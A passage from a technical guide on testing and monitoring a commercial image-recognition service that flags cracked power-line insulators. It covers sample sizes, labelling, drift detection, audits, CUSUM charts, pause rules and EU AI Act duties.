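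Other companies' photographs are unlikely to fill gaps in the test set. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) explains that defects are rare and that utilities often keep their inspection images private. Artificial images of defects may help with training, but a service that finds artificial cracks may not find real ones.

The company also needs a reference standard, which is the procedure for deciding the correct label for each photograph. Two engineers could label every photograph independently, without seeing the service's answers, and a third could settle disagreements. The company should keep the disputed photographs in the test, since they are probably hard for the service too. A crew should climb the tower to inspect some of the insulators directly, because engineers working from a photograph can miss the same faint crack as the service.

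When cracks are rare, a few labelling mistakes can greatly distort a service's measured sensitivity. Suppose a service flags 180 of 200 cracked insulators and 5% of the 9,800 intact ones. If the engineers wrongly label 1% of the intact insulators as cracked, the test set appears to contain 298 cracked insulators. The service flags about 185 of them, so its apparent sensitivity falls from 90% to 62%. The company can remove these errors by rechecking only the 298 photographs labelled "cracked".

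### How many photographs the test needs

The number of photographs needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 139 cracked insulators. At a prevalence of 2%, the company would need about 6,950 randomly drawn photographs to find that many, which would take three weeks of flights. The same photographs would include about 6,811 intact insulators, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about half a percentage point. Halving the margin for sensitivity would require four times as many photographs.

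If a service makes no mistakes in a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A service with a true miss rate of q would find all n cracks with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the miss rate. A service that found all 300 cracks in a test could still miss about 1% in use.

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* checks that a live person is in front of the camera. In an iBeta test, it accepted all 300 genuine attempts, but it could still reject up to about 1% of genuine users, or 10,000 in a million. The true limit may be higher, because AWS does not say how many people made the attempts.

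#### Repeated photographs of one insulator

The calculations assume that each photograph adds independent information. Four pictures of the same cracked insulator add much less than pictures of four different ones, because a service that misses the crack in one picture will often miss it in the others. With m photographs per insulator,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the service's results agree for the same insulator, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. If 140 photographs show 35 cracked insulators four times each and ρ is 0.8, the effective number is only 41, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to about 9. Collecting for longer may not help much either, because next month's flights will photograph the same cracks again unless crews have repaired them.

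Repeated photographs of the same object can also make a trained model look more accurate than it is. Microsoft's customisation tool estimates a custom model's accuracy by setting aside some of the customer's training images for testing. If photographs of the same insulator are in both the training set and the test set, the model is tested on an insulator it has already seen. The customer should therefore keep all photographs from one tower in the same set.

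#### Testing with fewer labels

Instead of labelling 6,950 random photographs, the company can label more of the ones likely to show a crack and correct for this afterwards. Suppose it sorts a month's photographs by the service's score for "cracked" and labels a different share of each band:

| Score | Photographs | Labelled | Weight | Cracks found | Estimated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 670 | 670 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
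| 40 to 79 | 1,330 | 665 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Below 40 | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,135 | | 189 | 206 |

The weight is the number of photographs in the band divided by the number labelled. With a threshold of 80, the estimated sensitivity is 180/206, or 87%. Without the weights it would be 180/189, or 95%, which is much too high. *Agile Modeling* (2023) describes both versions of this method but leaves the weights out of its experiments. That can work for comparing models, but the power company needs the weights to estimate how many cracks it will miss.

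The estimate still depends heavily on the lowest band, where each crack found counts as ten. If the engineers had found none there, the estimated sensitivity would have been 92%. But finding none in 800 photographs would still be consistent with a rate as high as 3/800, or 30 cracks in the whole band, which would lower the sensitivity to about 80%. The company should therefore avoid checking too few of the photographs that the service rates as safe.

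Importance sampling gives each photograph its own chance of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) notes that researchers consider this more effective than sampling by band. *Active Testing* (2021) reports that choosing images to label specifically for the evaluation gives much more precise estimates from fewer labels.

A cheap model's guesses can also reduce the number of labels needed, as *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) explains. The company has the cheap model guess how likely the service is to be wrong on each photograph, then corrects the average guess using a random labelled sample:

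estimated error rate = average guess for all photographs + average of (actual error − guess) in the labelled sample

If the guesses average 4% over all 10,000 photographs and 4.2% in the labelled sample, they can be corrected using the service's actual error rate in that sample. If that rate is 5.2%, the estimate is 4% + (5.2% − 4.2%) = 5%. Good guesses make the estimate more precise, while poor ones make it less precise but don't bias it. A company new to this will find sampling by score easier to explain and check.

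### Acceptance limits and subgroups

The company should set its acceptance limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can keep trying thresholds and prompts until the service passes by luck, or see a score of 82% and then decide that this is good enough.

A limit has to allow for chance. If the company requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 85%, the service would have to find at least 127 of the 139 cracked insulators, calculated by the Wilson method, which suits proportions near 100%. A service with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only a little over a third of the time. The test would need about 360 cracked insulators to give that service an 80% chance of passing. A sample of 139 is therefore large enough for a rough estimate, but too small for a fair test against a limit only five points below the true value.

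The company also needs separate results for each drone model, season, region and insulator type, and some of these groups will be small. If only 14 of the 139 cracked insulators are polymer and the service finds 13 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on polymer cracks runs from about 69% to 99%. The company could collect more images of cracked polymer insulators or keep sending polymer insulators to inspectors.

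Small groups can also distort an average that gives every group equal weight. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues averaged sensitivity over seven conditions, two of which had only nine test images combined. Those two conditions moved the average by 22.9 points in opposite directions.

### Comparing the service with the alternatives

A sensitivity of 90% is an improvement if inspectors currently find 80% of cracks, but worse if they find 95%. Few companies know how many cracks their inspectors miss. The power company should test its inspectors on the same photographs and against the same reference standard, without telling them which photographs belong to the test.

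A team validating a service should also train a simple model of its own. Zhang and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, and tested them on the same images as the multimodal models. Swin-T had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 97.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the best fine-tuned multimodal model, had 97.1%. The two gave different answers on 48 of the 2,021 test images, and each was right on 24.

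The simple model needed plenty of examples, though:

| Training examples per class | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.5% | 71.7% |
| 16 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| 128 | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| All | 96.5% | 97.2% |

The power company could collect 128 cracked insulators in about three weeks, which would be enough data for this comparison. Those insulators must not also appear in the test.

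A comparison between models is fair only if every model gets the same photographs at a similar resolution. A fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B beat ResNet-50 by 20.5 points at naming the type of defect, but ResNet-50 had received images shrunk to 224 pixels square, while InternVL had received about twelve times as many pixels. When retrained on larger images, ResNet-50 matched InternVL.

The choice of towers can also determine which model scores higher. When Zhang and colleagues separated training and test images by tower, using 14 towers, ResNet-50 found on average 95% of the cases of each condition and Qwen3-VL-8B found 91%. However, Qwen scored higher in one of the three training runs. The power company should therefore be wary of a small difference measured on a few towers.

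### The silent trial

After a service has passed tests on stored photographs, the company should run a silent trial for a month or more, sending live photographs to the service while inspectors work as before without seeing its answers. This tests the whole process, including uploads, compression and the software that reads the labels.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto hospital's test of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected that the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney were responsible, but adding this information to the model barely helped.

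The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from processed JPEGs, while the new images were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers had found this fix using the same images, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new images, where the AUROC was 0.91. The power company should likewise repeat the trial after any substantial fix.

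Kwong and colleagues also reported results by subgroup, but the trial provides little evidence about girls or about children with swelling in both kidneys. Only six of the kidney examinations that led to surgery came from girls, and only one came from a child with swelling in both kidneys. The reported sensitivity was nonetheless 100% for both groups, with confidence intervals of 100% to 100%.

A silent trial still needs correct labels. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC and precision, but far fewer described checking the system's outputs against correct diagnoses established on site. In the power company's trial, engineers would have to label a sample of unflagged photographs as well as flagged ones to estimate how many cracks the service had missed. There were no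 formal guidelines for silent trials, although the CANAIRI project is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Choosing what to do

The company can now compare the options in money. Suppose the trial month has 200 cracked insulators, an engineer's glance at a photograph costs $1, and the running costs include staff time for maintaining each model:

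| Option | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost of errors | Running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers look at every photograph | 92% | 99% | $8,040 | $10,000 | $18,040 |
| Service as it is | 90% | 95% | $17,400 | $15 | $17,415 |
| Fine-tuned service | 94% | 98% | $8,480 | $2,000 | $10,480 |
| The company's own model | 94% | 98% | $8,480 | $5,000 | $13,480 |

The unmodified service appears to save $625 a month, but this is too little to act on because a difference of 5 percentage points in sensitivity amounts to 10 cracks a month, or $3,800. The company should use a service unmodified only if it meets the limits for every important group of photographs and clearly beats present practice.

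Fine-tuning is attractive when the service already ranks most cracked insulators above intact ones and the company has enough labelled cracks for separate training and test sets. In the table, it saves about $7,600 a month, well above that margin. The company's own model costs $3,000 a month more to run, but the company controls when it changes, which may be worth the extra cost if an unexpected update could cause a power cut.

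Sometimes the right decision is to reject the proposed use. If experienced engineers cannot agree on which photographs show a crack, the pictures may not contain enough information, in which case better cameras would help more than a better model. The required accuracy may also be impossible to verify. To show that a service misses no more than 0.1% of cracks, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 different cracked insulators without a single miss, and photographing that many would take at least 15 months. The company could still use the service to sort the inspectors' queue, provided the inspectors looked at every photograph.

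The company needs to test the service again after any later change, but it does not always need new photographs. If it changes only the threshold, it can recalculate the results from the saved scores. If the model or prompt changes, it needs to send the test photographs through the service again, and if the labelling rule changes, it needs to relabel them. New drones, regions or seasons require new photographs. A fine-tuned model is a new model, so the original service's results do not apply to it.

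Google Cloud usually gives 90 days' notice before switching models, which leaves time to test the new one. Microsoft advises customers leaving Image Analysis to test a replacement in a staging environment, separate from their live system. If the power company already has a labelled test set, it could send those photographs to the new model on the day of the announcement and spend the rest of the notice period deciding whether to switch.

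## Measuring performance after deployment

Once the power company starts using the service, it no longer has a correct label for every photograph. Inspectors look only at the flagged photographs, about 670 out of 10,000 a month. The company can compare new photographs with older ones, estimate accuracy from the service's scores, or pay engineers to label a sample. The first two methods are cheaper and faster, but only labels show whether the service still finds cracks.

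### Comparing new images with old ones

A drift detector tests whether two sets of images could plausibly come from the same distribution. It needs a reference set, such as the photographs on which the company validated the service, and a recent set, but no labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this procedure:

1. Convert each image into a short list of numbers. These can be features from a separate network or the scores that the classifier gives to each label.
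2. For each number in the list, find the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two sets, max_z |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. Calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
4. If the list has K numbers, report a change when the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. This Bonferroni correction allows for the K chances of a false alarm.

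Suppose 30% of the reference photographs and 45% of January's score below 20 for "cracked", and the gap between the two sets is widest at that score. With 500 photographs in each set, a widest gap above about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level, so this gap of 0.15 counts as a change. With 100 in each set, the threshold rises to about 0.19, and the same gap does not count as one.

Rabanser and colleagues altered two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The classifier's own scores worked best overall for detecting these shifts, which helps customers who receive little besides the scores. A test on the scores detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When the researchers altered only a tenth of the images, the rates were 25% and 66%. Removing examples of one class was especially hard to detect, and the test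 caught 40% of these shifts with 1,000 images. The effect of the power company's replacement programme, which cuts cracked insulators from 2% of photographs to 0.5%, would be even harder to detect.

#### Changes that do no harm

In another experiment, the reference set showed objects from one side and the new set showed them from the other. The detector found the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. A low p-value is strong evidence that the images have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the service is still accurate on them.

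In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier for 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a hospital system near Toronto between 2016 and 2020. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one. Using image features together with the classifier's outputs, they detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. An average over 14 findings can hide a fall in one of them, and when they simulated other shifts, the results for single findings did change more than the averages.

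In other cases, a detected shift does coincide with worse performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a switch to X-rays from another manufacturer's machines, and that the model's performance also fell.

#### Losses that go undetected

A detector can also fail to raise an alert when accuracy falls. The simplest reason is a small sample. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent set with X-rays of men only. With 4,000 images in each set, the detector found the change once they had replaced 40% of the recent set, but with 500 images in each, the p-value never fell below 0.1.

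Sensitivity also varied with patients' age. The detector flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. If polymer insulators make up 2% of the power company's photographs and the service misses every crack in them, a detector may not flag anything unusual. It will also miss a change in the engineers' definition of a crack, because the photographs stay the same.

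Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a detected change matters. The company trains a small classifier to tell old photographs from new ones, picks the photographs it most confidently classifies as new, and has engineers label them. If the service does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than a full test, but it exaggerates the overall loss of performance because it selects the most unusual photographs.

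### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods go further and turn the service's outputs into an estimate of its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed one called average thresholded confidence. It uses a labelled set of familiar images and an unlabelled set of new ones:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on the labelled images.
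2. Find the score t below which the same share of those images fall.
3. Take the share of new images that score below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the service is wrong on 5% of the labelled photographs, and 5% of its scores on them are below 62. If 9% of January's photographs score below 62, the estimated accuracy is 91%. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but the method assumes that the share of scores below 62 still matches the error rate after the shift.

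That assumption often holds quite well. For one network, the estimates were wrong by an average of 0.8 percentage points on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet and 2.7 points on satellite images. Averaging the network's confidence instead gave errors of 6.0 and 12.8 points. But when the new images showed subtypes of a class that were missing from training, as polymer insulators would be, the new method's average error rose to between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset.

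Even the good results are not precise enough for the power company. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number of missed cracks doubles from 20 to 40, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, too little for the company to notice without a far more precise estimate.

#### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can be right for every shift. To see why, suppose the service flags every insulator with a dark line across it. Of 1,000 labelled photographs, 100 have such a line, which is a crack in 50 of them and a shadow in the other 50. There are no other cracks, so the service is right 95% of the time. The next month, 200 of 1,000 photographs have a line.

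If this is covariate shift, a line still has an even chance of being a crack, so the service is wrong on 100 photographs and its accuracy is 90%. If it is prevalence shift, shadows fall on intact insulators as often as before and the extra lines are mostly cracks. About 156 of the 200 lines are then cracks and 44 are shadows, so accuracy is 95.6%. The photographs and the scores can be identical in both cases, so the company cannot use them alone to work out which accuracy is correct. It has to know something about the cause of the shift or label some of the photographs.

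#### Agreement between models

Comparing two models' answers requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* to estimate the line that relates accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it. They took many neural networks and measured how often each pair gave the same answer on images from before and after the shift. Whenever the networks' accuracies fell close to a line, so did their agreement rates, and the two lines nearly coincided. The slope m and intercept c of the agreement line can therefore be used to estimate those of the accuracy line. On satellite images, m was 0.954 and c was −0.121 on the probit scale, so a network with 80% accuracy before the shift should have about 75% after it. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 74%.

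Scattered agreement rates also give users some warning not to rely on the method's estimate. On Camelyon17's tissue images and on photographs from wildlife cameras, neither the agreement rates (R² of 0.23 and 0.42) nor the accuracies formed a clear line.

For a commercial service, the main obstacle is the set of networks this method requires. Baek and colleagues used 50 for ImageNet and at least 150 for each of the other shifts in their main results. The power company could train its own networks, but a service trained on a provider's undisclosed images may not lie on the line they form, just as CLIP did not lie on the line for ordinary ImageNet models.

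#### The suitability filter

A customer may only want to know whether accuracy has fallen by more than it can tolerate. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for this. The provider of a model supplies two labelled sets, and the user supplies unlabelled images:

1. From each answer, compute signals such as the highest score and the gap between the top two.
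2. On the first labelled set, fit a logistic regression that uses these signals to estimate the probability that an answer is correct.
3. Average the estimated probabilities on the second labelled set, and again on the user's images.
4. Test whether the user's average is lower by more than a margin m. If the test can rule this out, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, though it occasionally did after a smaller fall. The filter covers only covariate shift and average accuracy, so it could approve a service that misses every crack in polymer insulators.

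It also assumes that the estimated probabilities are still right, on average, for the user's images. Pouget and colleagues recommend checking this with a small labelled sample and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

Each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the margin is 3 points. The filter estimates 92% accuracy on the test set, where the true accuracy is 91%, and 90% on the user's images, where it is 85%. Then m′ = 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so the estimate for the user's images would have to be at least 1 point higher than the estimate for the test set. It is 2 points lower, so the filter correctly withholds approval.

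Many of the signals require the model's full outputs, which vision services seldom return. The power company would have only one or two scores per photograph to work with.

#### Ensemble monitors

A customer whose vision service returns only a yes or no can still compare its answers with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, did this for an FDA-cleared commercial product that detects bleeding in brain scans. They trained five networks for the same task on 18,370 public scans, then ran them alongside the product on 2,919 scans from their own hospital.

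| Product's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding, correct | 632 | 151 |
| Bleeding, wrong | 21 | 39 |
| No bleeding, correct | 847 | 697 |
| No bleeding, wrong | 117 | 415 |

Fang and colleagues do not make clear whether "positive" in their counts describes the scan or the product's answer. If it describes the product's answer, the only reading consistent with the 1,315 scans that showed bleeding, the product missed 532 of them. In 117 of those cases (22%), all five networks also missed the bleeding, so a doctor who relied on the monitor would have been wrongly reassured. The method relies on the networks and the product making different mistakes, but they can all miss a very faint bleed.

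A larger share of the monitor's warnings are false when the condition is rarer. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of reviewing the "no bleeding" answers that all five networks contradicted. With bleeding in 30% of scans, these reviews raised accuracy by 3.4% in relative terms, and 1.1% of cases were reviewed needlessly. With bleeding in 5% of scans, accuracy rose by 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases were reviewed needlessly. The power company might still accept a trade-off like the second one, because a missed crack costs it as much as 380 reviews of a photograph.

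### Labelling a sample

An audit avoids these assumptions. Suppose engineers check 500 random unflagged photographs a month. At a sensitivity of 90%, the service misses 20 cracks among the 9,330 unflagged photographs, and the audit finds about one of them. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the service misses 40, and the audit finds about two. These counts vary so much by chance that the company can barely tell whether sensitivity has fallen. If it raises an alarm at four or more cracks, it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, but only a 17% chance of detecting the drop. To detect it about 84% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, engineers would have to check about 4,700 photographs a month.

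Sampling by score makes better use of the 500 photographs. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed cracks are among the 1,330 photographs that score between 40 and 79, and the other four are among the 8,000 that score below 40. The engineers take 400 photographs from the higher band and 100 from the lower one.

| Audit of 500 photographs | Cracks expected at 90% sensitivity | Cracks expected at 80% | Alarm at | False-alarm chance | Chance of catching the doubling |
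|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4 or more | 2% | 17% |
| By score | 4.9 | 9.7 | 10 or more | 3% | 51% |

The improvement depends on the missed cracks still having fairly high scores. If a new camera makes 20 more cracks score below 40, the audit by score will find only 0.25 of them on average, compared with about one in the random audit. The company could guard against this by checking more low-scoring photographs whenever a drift detector raises an alarm.

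The audit also has to keep up with the mix of live images. Kore and colleagues give an invented example of a hospital that checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, which is 9% in all. If nine tenths of the patients are now women but the hospital still samples 90 men, the audit continues to show 9%, while the true share is about 19%. (Kore and colleagues give 9.8% and 23%, which are roughly the ratios of wrong alerts to correct ones.)

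#### Prediction-powered inference

As in the test before deployment, a cheap second model can guess the answers, and a labelled sample can correct its average guess. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate confidence intervals for this kind of estimate. With n labelled photographs, N unlabelled ones, guesses f and true answers Y,

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N)

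The two σ² terms are the variances of the guesses' errors and of the guesses themselves. The interval is valid even if the guesses are poor, but it is narrow only if they are good.

Suppose the company wants to estimate the service's overall error rate, which is about 5%. If Y is 1 when the service makes an error and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.0475. The company labels 500 random photographs and leaves 9,500 unlabelled. The labels alone give a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. Using f, the prediction of Y, on the unlabelled photographs as well reduces the margin to 1.5 points if the variance of f − Y is 0.0275 and that of f is 0.02. Achieving the same margin with labels alone would take about 830 labelled photographs.

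The method can make estimates of missed cracks less precise. Only 0.2% of unflagged photographs show a crack. Suppose the second model guesses "cracked" for 5% of them, including every missed crack. Nearly all of these guesses are wrong, and they add so much noise that the interval becomes more than four times as wide as it would be without the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every guess by a constant λ. A well-chosen λ ensures that the estimate is no less precise than one from labels alone. In this example, the best λ is about 0.04, and it reduces the variance by only 4%, far less than sampling by score would.

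According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the method requires that the labelled and unlabelled photographs come from the same population, or that the company weight them to correct for unequal chances of selection. The company must also not train the second model on the labels it later uses for the correction, because the guesses would then look more accurate than they are and the interval would be too narrow.

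#### Late and missing labels

In everyday work, the company gets labels only for flagged photographs, because inspectors see only those. It can therefore measure precision but not sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, precision would fall from 27% to 25%, but the same would happen if sensitivity stayed the same and the number of cracked insulators fell from 200 to about 178. The company cannot tell from the flagged photographs alone which change occurred.

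A statistical correction cannot fill this gap. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown answer, every method they tried was biased, including a plain average of the labels. Weighting also fails if unflagged photographs have no chance of getting a label. Reports of broken insulators reveal some missed cracks, but only those that led to a failure. The company itself therefore has to choose some unflagged photographs for labelling.

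Labels can also arrive late. If a crew takes six weeks to inspect an insulator, the company will have processed another 14,000 photographs before it learns that the service missed a crack. It should group results by the month the photograph was taken, and wait until most of a month's results are in before measuring that month's performance. If crews visit the most obvious cracks first, the earliest results will make the service look better than it is.

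Automated labels are quicker to produce, but their accuracy can change as the images change. Hospitals, for example, often use software to extract diagnoses from doctors' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a change in the patient population could also affect this software and hide a fall in the vision model's accuracy.

### Testing every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the company runs it every day, it can expect about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A stricter significance level reduces the false alarms but misses small changes that last for weeks.

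A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations instead of judging each day separately. On an ordinary day the service flags about 22 of the company's 333 photographs, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Let z_t be the number flagged on day t, minus the usual number, divided by the standard deviation. The chart tracks

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5, ordinary days tend to pull the sum back towards zero. If the service starts flagging 27 photographs a day, each day adds about 0.5 on average, and the sum passes 5 after about ten days.

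The table compares four rules for detecting a lasting rise of one standard deviation. The figures are approximate and assume that daily counts are independent and normally distributed.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 20 days | 4 days |
| Daily test at the 0.1% level | 940 days | 52 days |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 days | 8 days |
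| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 days | 10 days |

At the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM chart detects a change about five times as fast as the strict daily test. Raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days but reduces the rate of false alarms by a factor of nearly three. In practice, false alarms will be more frequent than in the table, because drones often photograph the same stretch of line in the same weather for several days in a row.

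A second sum can track falls in the number of flagged photographs, but it would still be slow to reveal missed cracks. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the service would flag only 0.7 fewer photographs a day, and a chart with h = 5 would take more than nine months on average to signal the change. The chart is better suited to detecting large changes, such as a new camera that doubles the number of false alarms.

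*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tests a related method in simulations with 100 medical images a day for 60 days. The method detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a switch from one X-ray collection to another. Both changes were abrupt, so the simulations provide less evidence about how well the method detects gradual ones.

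When the company has a single question to settle, such as whether an update has reduced sensitivity, it can use a sequential test, in which engineers label photographs in batches and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking the data five times, each at the 5% level, would give a 14% chance of a false positive. Pouget and colleagues mention two standard remedies. Pocock's design keeps the overall chance at 5% by using a level of about 1.6% at each of the five checks. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires very strong evidence at the first check and relaxes the level to about 4% by the last, so it rarely stops very early but loses little power if the test runs to the end.

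### Finding the cause

The service's scores can change because the provider updated the model or because the incoming photographs changed, and a detector that uses only the scores reacts to both. To separate the two causes, the company needs one measurement that holds the images fixed and another that holds the model fixed. It can get the first by running the service on the frozen test set, and the second by computing features of its live photographs with a downloaded network that it never updates, such as DINOv3.

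| Answers on the frozen set | Features of live photographs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | An update by the provider |
| Unchanged | Changed | New drones, sites, weather or file processing |
| Changed | Changed | Both |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Chance, a new threshold or labelling rule, or a shift too small to detect |

When both the service and the photographs have changed, the company can send last month's live photographs to the service again to separate the two effects. Suppose the service flagged 6.7% of them at the time and now flags 8.0% of the same files, while it flags 9.5% of this month's photographs. The update then accounts for 1.3 percentage points of the rise, and the new photographs account for 1.5.

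This works for flagged photographs because it needs no labels. But the company needs labelled cracks from both months to divide up a fall in sensitivity the same way.

### Pausing and returning to service

Kore and colleagues call for institutions to set out what staff should do after a detector raises an alarm. The power company should write its rules before the first alarm, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running, and name the person who can pause it. Its rules might be:

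| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Live photographs have changed, but the frozen set has not | Within a week, label 100 of the most unusual photographs and add low-scoring ones to the next audit |
| Answers on the frozen set have changed by more than the usual variation | On the same day, recalculate sensitivity and specificity on the full labelled test set |
| An audit raises an alarm | Label a second sample within days, and pause if it confirms the problem |
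| Sensitivity on the test set is below the acceptance limit, or calls to the service fail | Pause at once |

A drift alarm should not trigger a pause by itself, because many changes in images are harmless and a pause is expensive. If engineers have to look at every photograph at $1 each, a pause costs about $10,000 a month. The company can often limit the pause to the affected photographs. If the service fails only on images from a new drone that takes a tenth of the photographs, the cost is about $1,000 a month.

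During a pause, the company can still use the service to put suspicious photographs at the top of the queue, but it has to stop treating unflagged photographs as safe. It also has to recheck the photographs that the service cleared before the alarm. If the last satisfactory audit was 20 days earlier, about 6,200 unflagged photographs are in doubt, and the engineers should start with those with the highest scores.

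Before ending the pause, the company retests the service, using stored photographs after an update or newly labelled ones if the live images have changed. The service can return when it meets the original acceptance limits on photographs that nobody used to choose the fix. A chart that has returned to normal is not enough, because the snow may have melted while the problem remains. For the first month after the service returns, the company could double the size of its audits. It should also restart the CUSUM chart at zero and set new usual values if the threshold or the model has changed.

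## What regulators require and what users do

The power company chose its own rules for testing, auditing and pausing the service. For some uses, the law imposes similar duties. A cloud company sells one service for thousands of purposes, most of them harmless, so these laws depend heavily on how the service is used. A customer who uses it for a new purpose can take on duties that the cloud company never had.

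The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers recruitment, some face recognition and parts of the electricity supply. The Act gives separate duties to providers, who generally develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. The company that runs a vision service is not always the "provider" in this legal sense.

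### When a customer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* reproduces the rule as amended in July 2026. A customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A customer can change the purpose without modifying the model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general tool to create an agent that sifts job applications. A firm that built an X-ray reader on a general multimodal model would usually become the provider of a high-risk system too.

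Under the Commission's draft guidelines, regulators infer a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a cloud company advertised its service for reading X-rays, it would have trouble blaming the customer for that use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to determine.

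The new provider has to manage risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system or have an outside body do so, and register it in an EU database where the Act requires this. That is difficult for someone who has never seen the training images, so the original provider has to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, defines this help as technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also makes breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

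The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. Microsoft already forbids the use of Image Analysis for medical diagnosis, though it is unclear whether a ban on one high-risk use would release the company from helping with others. A customer who ignored such a ban could take on all of a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

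A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The provider can cite this rule when negotiating with a cloud company, but a company that does not want the business can refuse to sign. The provider would then do better to find another supplier or train its own model.

### Whether the insulator service is high-risk

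If the power company operates in the EU, its vision service is high-risk only when it is a safety component of the electricity supply, a condition that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". Since July 2026, safety components have been those intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or those whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of quality control or efficiency does not count.

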